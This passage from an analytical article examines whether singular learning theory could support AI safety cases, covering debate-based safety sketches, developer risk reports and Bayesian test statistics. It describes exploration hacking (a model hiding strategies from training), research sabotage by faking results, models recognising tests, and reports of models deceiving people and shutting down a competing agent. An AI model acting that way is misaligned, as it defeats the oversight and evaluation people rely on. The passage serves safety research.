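This is feasible for the counting rule in the bracket task, since the frequency of strings like "))((" in a given distribution is easy to calculate. But even Wang and Murfet's three examples of the nesting rule scored about 0.91 on the withheld strings, so knowing that a network has mostly learned the intended rule leaves a failure rate of about 9% unexplained. Language models will probably match any single rule less closely, since Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the programs these models learn to behave like collections of partial programs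 and rules of thumb.

Distribution shift may also affect some structures more than others. Murfet told Filan that patterns which explain many different observations, such as arithmetic, may become more deeply embedded in a network than the behaviour developers add through alignment training. If conditions change, the network might keep the deeper structures and lose the shallower ones, which would leave it capable but no longer aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research showing that further training can easily undo safety training, which suggests that present methods make shallow changes.

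Murfet answers that the theory could be extended to measure how well each structure withstands changes in the data. He says his group has ideas for doing this but the work is at an early stage. The LLC itself cannot provide such a measure, because it does not reflect mechanisms that never activate in training.

### Can someone name the unwanted solution in advance?

The free energy formula compares solutions that someone has already identified, which is how Murfet described its use to Filan. A certificate has to account for the combined probability of all unwanted solutions, including any the developer missed. A million solutions with a probability of 10⁻¹² each would have a combined probability of one in a million. If the developer overlooked another with a probability of 10%, the calculation would not reveal the omission.

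This could easily happen. Emergent misalignment surprised the experts, for example, so they would probably have left it off a list of unwanted solutions.

A developer who listed only the shortest programs that fit the training data might miss a longer one that Bayesian learning prefers. Murfet warns that Bayesian learning does not rank programs by the length of their descriptions. He and his student Will Troiani studied idealised computers that sometimes make errors, and found that, in theory, Bayesian learning somewhat favours programs that tolerate those errors. It can therefore prefer a long, robust program to a short, fragile one.

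The items on the list may not be separate. A large model learns many things at once, and an unwanted tendency might develop through many small changes in different parts of the network. To address this, Murfet's group measures the LLC of one part at a time. Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear whether the theory's description of distinct phases applies to very large models.

A developer could try to avoid listing the alternatives by showing that the intended solution has nearly all the posterior probability, which would leave little for the others to share. But calculating that probability requires the total weight of the parameter space, so the sampler would have to find every important valley in the loss landscape. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend local sampling partly because global convergence seems unlikely for networks like these. Murfet also doubts that anyone will ever have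 an accurate model of the whole posterior for a large network.

### Is the necessary understanding out of reach?

Some critics think that the relationship between data, structure and generalisation is too complicated to understand well enough, and that effort should go into policy and safeguards on deployed models instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers have already found rich structure in large language models with fairly simple methods. They add that larger models may be easier to understand, because extra capacity could let them converge on simpler representations that many models share. They also point out that the inside of a star seemed permanently inaccessible until physicists learned to infer it from observations.

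Interpretability findings refute the extreme view that networks are incomprehensible, but they are weaker evidence about certificates, because finding a thousand meaningful features in a model does not show that it lacks a harmful one. The comparison with stars has a similar limit. A theory of stellar interiors can be very successful if it gets temperature and pressure approximately right, but a certificate has to rule out rare exceptions.

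Another objection is that the theory may not be useful even if it is correct. In the experiments so far, researchers could have answered the same questions by testing the networks directly, but a certificate is most valuable where direct testing is impossible. Defenders of the theory reply that these experiments are meant to validate its basic claims, and that a validated theory supports conclusions well beyond the cases tested. Scientists in other fields come to trust theories this way. But the experiments have to test the kind of claim that people will later rely on, and none so far has checked a predicted probability.

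### Which assumptions matter most to the number

This section ranks the assumptions by how far an error in each could move a claimed bound of one in a million, and by whether a larger predicted margin in favour of the intended solution would help.

| Rank | Assumption | What an error could do | Would a larger margin help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has named every important unwanted solution | An omitted solution could have any probability | No |
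| 2 | Structure determines behaviour on new inputs | The intended solution could itself fail at any rate in use | No |
| 3 | Gradient descent follows the posterior | The odds could be wrong by an unknown factor, especially for rare outcomes | Only if someone can limit that factor |
| 4 | The theory covers staged training and reinforcement learning | The formula might not apply to the model at all | Only if someone can limit the effect of the feedback |
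| 5 | The large-sample formula is accurate | 20 neglected nats change the odds by a factor of 5 × 10⁸ | Yes, if it exceeds the neglected terms |
| 6 | LLC estimates are accurate | With a million examples, an error of 1 in the gap changes the odds a million-fold | Yes |

The LLC estimates come last because researchers can test them against exact values in at least some networks, and because a large gap can tolerate a large error. The large-sample formula's fifth place is less certain. If Vaintrob's worst case applies to real networks, the neglected terms could exceed any margin a developer could measure, and the formula would belong near the top.

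## How such a prediction could enter a safety case

A prediction that is too uncertain to certify a model on its own may still be useful if other evidence covers its weak points. A developer combines the prediction with that evidence in a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have since adopted them.

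### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a common layout in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, such as that it will not cause a catastrophe in a given use, and breaks this into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Evidence can be a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. An argument has to connect every claim to whatever supports it, and it can take three forms:

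- **Decomposition** splits a claim into several smaller ones. Unless these logically imply the original, the developer has to explain why they are enough.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. The developer has to explain why the replacement captures what matters.
- **Evidence incorporation** explains why a piece of evidence supports a claim.

The developer also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains how the case deals with each one.

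A prediction from singular learning theory might appear in this layout as follows (the example is invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model fails catastrophically on fewer than one request in a million |
| Decomposition | The model learned the intended solution, and that solution fails on fewer than one request in a million |
| Substitution | The Bayesian odds in favour of the intended solution stand in for the odds that training produces it |
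| Evidence | Estimated losses and LLCs of the intended solution and its rivals |
| Defeaters | A rival that nobody listed; a trigger that never appears in the training data |

The substitution is easy to overlook, because a developer who writes "the theory gives odds of a million to one" has already made it. If the safety case states it as a separate step, the developer has to defend it. The developer would also need to state and defend the other assumptions behind such a prediction separately, such as the accuracy of the LLC estimates.

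Published work sometimes omits the argument connecting evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises one template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence. The same omission would be worse for a learning-theory prediction, because people who accept the LLC estimates may still disagree about whether those estimates are relevant to safety.

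### What the debate sketch requires of training

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre, sends back a paper, and starts afresh each time.

The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. In this version of debate, one AI system breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, which determines how the two systems are rewarded. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both systems.

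The safety case then makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do much better with a different policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this deployment.

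Buhl and colleagues describe this as the first safety case sketch to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence. The first two claims go from a fact about training to a failure rate over inputs, as a certificate based on learning theory would also have to.

The first claim is hard to support. The company can observe that further training has stopped helping, but the systems might have settled on the wrong behaviour through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, in order to hide it from people. The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to get one.

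The second claim requires accurate human judgements and a way to stop a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. It also requires that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank for this last condition and for their guess that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium.

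Buhl and colleagues mention singular learning theory only as a possible tool. One of their six suggestions for obtaining an exploration guarantee is using susceptibilities to look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward, which might reveal that a model has been holding back. They also say learning theory might produce evidence that training does not get stuck before reaching the global equilibrium. They do not rely on either, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

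The fourth claim depends heavily on the kind of harm in question. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, or ten bad actions per run, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the agent will almost never reach 50. But it could also average ten by taking 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. The error rate therefore has to hold within each run, as well as on average across runs.

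When a single action can be catastrophic, the fourth claim is false and continued training comes too late to help. Buhl and colleagues accept that their sketch does not work in such cases. They suggest that the same methods might be extended, for example by checking candidate actions before the system takes one, but are far from confident that this would be enough.

### What developers publish about misalignment

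In September 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases that would cover training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

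Most of the recommendations concern ordinary engineering practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviewing training datasets, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and stopping a run if a model recognises tests too often. The recommendations cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi also lists worst-case stress tests and written dissents before a run. He thinks all of these together would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Neither summary includes a prediction from learning theory.

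Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also said that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating models from the internet and restricting what they can do.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the requirements for passing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is closely related to the loss that learning theory studies, but here it measures ability, and a model with excellent perplexity could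 have any goal.

Anthropic's approach to misalignment looks more like a complete safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is built around numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and four others support it:

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
2. Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
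3. It is somewhat unlikely that the specific training processes used for these models produced it.
4. It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

None of these lines of evidence supports more than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion requires them to be at least partly independent. Suppose each line is four times as likely to look good for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent lines would multiply the odds of alignment by 256. If all four looked good for the same reason, such as models behaving well when an input looks like a test, they would multiply the odds by only 4.

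A prediction from learning theory would best support the third claim, because that claim concerns what a particular training process is likely to produce. Anthropic's wording of the claims refers to experience, training and assessment, but not to a theory of learning. A well-tested theory would be valuable here partly because its errors would probably have different causes from the errors of behavioural tests.

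Anthropic covers rare failures in a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It says the expected harm is low and argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 found no consistent hidden goals in that model but accepted that rare misalignment triggered by context was still possible.

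ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. It did so partly because a model had deceived people and shut down a competing agent in controlled tests. The rating can therefore change in response to evidence, but ratings in words are hard to check against later events.

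Tests play a large part in all these documents. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines how much such tests can support. It argues that safety cases often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in tests. As a counterexample, it cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of software flaws of one type. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt.

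Barnett and Thiergart are even more sceptical about tests for misalignment. A common test gives a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. Bad behaviour in this test reveals misalignment, but they argue that good behaviour can never be robust evidence of alignment, because the model may have recognised the test. Their objection is right for models that can tell tests from real use, but "never" is too strong for models that cannot.

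### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* assesses this work from the viewpoint of engineers who write safety cases for a living. It mainly objects that alignment safety cases tend to begin after development ends. The developer tests a finished system, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In aerospace, testing is only one step. An aircraft is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a safety case records those decisions and the hazards they were meant to control.

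OpenAI's guidelines partly address this complaint because they apply before a training run continues. Learning theory could in principle go further by explaining why particular training data should prevent a given flaw. Developers can currently say, in most cases, only that similar data worked before.

The same paper argues against splitting a safety case into separate parts for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect each other. This objection would apply to a prediction about a single stage. For instance, in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, further training seemed to reverse the effect of documents about misaligned AI.

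It also warns about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A precise number from an impressive theory could make this worse, because few of the people who approve a deployment could challenge it.

### Four roles for theory

A theory can do several different jobs in a safety case, and some need much less evidence than others.

| Role | What theory contributes | Evidence needed | If the theory is wrong |
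|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bound | The failure rate itself | Support for every assumption, and checks of predicted probabilities | The bound has no support |
| Carrying test results over to deployment | A reason why a failure rate measured in tests should hold in use | Correct forecasts on new kinds of input, including for models with planted flaws | The test results apply only to inputs like those in the test |
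| Prior confidence | The probability, before testing, that the model has no such flaw | A record of similar predictions, including those that failed | The combined estimate is too low, though failures in testing may reveal the mistake |
| Guide to data and tests | Suggestions about what to train on and where to look | Better results than cheaper methods on the same budget | The developer wastes effort, but valid test results still stand |

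The most ambitious use of such a prediction is to bound the failure rate directly. Confidence in a predicted rate of one in a billion requires success in predicting the probabilities of more common outcomes, and reasons to think that the theory remains accurate for rare ones. Singular learning theory does not yet have that success with more common outcomes.

A theory could carry test results over to deployment even if the model behaves somewhat differently there. If the theory could justify a claim that failures are at most 100 times as common in use as in testing, 3 million clean tests would still limit the failure rate in use to about one in 10,000. The developer might support that claim by arguing that the same internal mechanisms handle both sets of inputs. A fair trial of the theory would include models with hidden triggers and require theorists to forecast, from the models' internals,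 which ones would change their behaviour on new inputs. The LLC alone would not be enough to make these forecasts, because it does not reflect mechanisms that never activate on the training data.

Prior confidence is easier to establish. Suppose researchers use a method to predict that certain models lack a certain flaw, and careful investigation later confirms 29 predictions in a row. They can then say with 95% confidence that such predictions are right more than 90% of the time, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Supporting a claim of 99% would take 299 correct predictions in a row, and supporting an error rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion. The new model also has to resemble the models in those earlier predictions, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

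A theory used as a guide needs only to be useful. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents review training datasets, and susceptibilities might direct them to the examples that most affect a worrying behaviour. Planting flaws in several models and comparing how many each method finds for the same amount of work would test this. Buhl and colleagues suggest using susceptibilities to detect exploration hacking, where the theory would also serve as a guide.

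Using a theory as a guide creates two problems. Tests that a theory selects are not a random sample of real inputs, so the developer cannot apply the rule of three without correcting for how the tests were chosen. And if the same theory selects both the training data and the tests, a blind spot in the theory will affect both. Testing on a separate random sample of real inputs avoids both problems, at least for failures common enough to appear in it.

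### Allowing for the chance that the theory is wrong

*The figures in this example are invented.* A theory gives a model a failure rate of one in a billion. The reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in this case the failure rate would be one in 1,000. The overall rate is

0.95 × (1 in a billion) + 0.05 × (1 in 1,000) ≈ 5 in 100,000.

This is about 50,000 times the rate the theory predicted, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. Even if the theory had predicted a rate of one in a trillion, the overall rate would still be about 5 in 100,000. To bring the overall rate below one in a million, the developer would have to reduce the chance that the theory is wrong from 5% to less than 0.1%, or show that the model would be fairly safe even if the theory were wrong.

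In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when a scientific argument puts the probability of a catastrophe far below the chance that the argument itself is flawed, the chance of a flaw matters more. The arguments they discussed included ones about the safety of particle colliders.

Nobody knows the chance that a theory is wrong, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero. A reviewer can instead try several values and see whether the decision changes. A record of the theory's past predictions would also help, as would asking its critics for estimates.

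The overall rate in the example is an average over two possibilities, that the model fails once in a billion requests or that it fails once in 1,000. Testing can easily distinguish them. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of passing 30,000 representative tests without a failure would be about one in 10 trillion. A reviewer who saw the model pass them all could practically rule out that rate.

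But this only works because the example sets the failure rate at exactly one in 1,000 if the theory is wrong. If the rate were one in 30,000 instead, the model would pass all 30,000 tests about 37% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs a method that does not assume a particular failure rate when the theory is wrong.

### Combining prior confidence with tests

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed such a method, called conservative Bayesian inference. The reviewer states only how confident they are that the failure rate is negligible, and the method then makes the worst-case assumption about the remaining possibilities.

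*The figures in this example are also invented.* Before testing, the reviewer is 90% confident that a model's failure rate is negligible, which the calculation treats as zero. The model then passes 30,000 representative tests. The method works as follows:

1. Suppose that in the remaining 10% of cases the failure rate is p. The model would then pass all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Use Bayes' rule to update the chance that the model is in this bad case, given that it passed.
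3. Multiply the updated chance by p. This gives the expected failure rate, which is

 0.1 × p(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ].

4. Find the value of p that makes the result as large as possible.

The worst value of p is about one in 29,000, because at a much higher rate the tests would almost certainly have revealed a failure, and at a much lower rate the model would rarely fail. A model with this rate has about a 35% chance of passing, so a clean result reduces the chance of the bad case from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by one in 29,000 gives an expected failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. Spreading the remaining 10% over several different rates could not raise this figure.

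From the tests alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. With the prior confidence included, the chance that the failure rate is above one in 10,000 is at most about 0.6%. Comparing these two results is fairer than citing the prior confidence's apparent improvement by a factor of about 75, which compares an expected rate with an upper limit.

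The tests provide much weaker evidence about lower rates. The chance that the failure rate is above one in a million could still be 9.7%, barely lower than the 10% before testing, because a model that fails slightly more often than that would almost always pass 30,000 tests. The reviewer could not certify with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, even though the expected rate is close to that. An expected rate may be good enough for a service in which many small failures add up, but it is less reassuring when the 3.8% could mean a catastrophe.

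More prior confidence lowers the expected rate roughly in proportion to the remaining doubt:

| Prior confidence that the failure rate is negligible | Highest expected rate after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.3 in a million |
| 90% | 1.3 in a million |
| 99% | 0.12 in a million |

Supplying prior confidence is therefore an attractive role for learning theory. Even 90% confidence is useful, so the theory no longer has to establish odds of a billion to one. However, as Littlewood and Strigini warned, prior confidence cannot make up for a shortage of tests when the target is very demanding.

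A prediction about which solution training produces would not by itself establish how confident a developer can be that the model almost never fails. The theory could be wrong, training could have produced an unwanted solution even if the theory is right, or the intended solution could fail too often. To claim 90% confidence, the developer has to show that these three chances add up to no more than 10%. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, the other two can add up to at most 5%.

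It matters even more that the tests are representative. Suppose the 10% doubt concerns a hidden trigger that appears in one request in 1,000 in real use but never in the tests. The model would pass every test whether or not it had the flaw, so passing would leave the doubt at 10%. The expected failure rate would be 10% of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000, however many tests the developer ran.

### Questions for a reviewer

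A developer who submits a learning-theory prediction should be able to answer these questions:

1. **What would count as a failure, and on which inputs?** If the case moves from a failure rate over training runs to a failure rate over inputs, the reviewer should ask for the argument that connects them.

2. **Did the developer register the prediction before training?** The registered version should include the list of unwanted solutions, the settings for estimating LLCs and the rule for deciding whether the prediction was right. Otherwise the developer could adjust any of these after seeing the result. An outside party should hold a dated copy.

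3. **Could the prediction have failed?** In the bracket experiment, random guessing would have got both directions right one time in four. If a reviewer gave a theory an even chance of being right, and the theory made that result certain, the success would raise their confidence to 80%. A result that was likely anyway should raise it much less.

4. **How many other predictions did the developer make?** Out of 20 predictions that each have a one-in-four chance of succeeding by luck, about five will succeed. A developer who reports only those five can make a useless theory look good.

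5. **Would a simpler method have done as well?** Someone who knows the data may be able to guess the same result. If so, the success is evidence for that person's judgement at least as much as for the theory.

6. **Does the method find flaws that someone else planted?** A separate team could train ten models and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to add a hidden flaw. Someone guessing would classify all ten correctly only once in 1,024 attempts. Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones, so success here is necessary but not sufficient.

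7. **Did the developer settle on the prior confidence before running the tests?** If the test results influenced it, the calculation counts them twice.

8. **Which changes would invalidate the prediction?** Further training, new tools or a different group of users could all do so. The case should name the changes that require a new prediction and the person responsible for noticing them.

9. **What can the reviewer check independently?** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that it redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. Access of that kind is enough to assess whether an argument is coherent. To check a learning-theory prediction, reviewers would also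 need the training data, copies of the model from different stages of training, and enough computing power to repeat the estimates.

10. **Does the case still hold without the prediction?** The reviewer can remove it and work out the risk again. If the deployment is still acceptable, an error in the theory will do little harm. If it isn't, the decision depends on the theory, and the reviewer should ask for an estimate of the risk if the theory is wrong.
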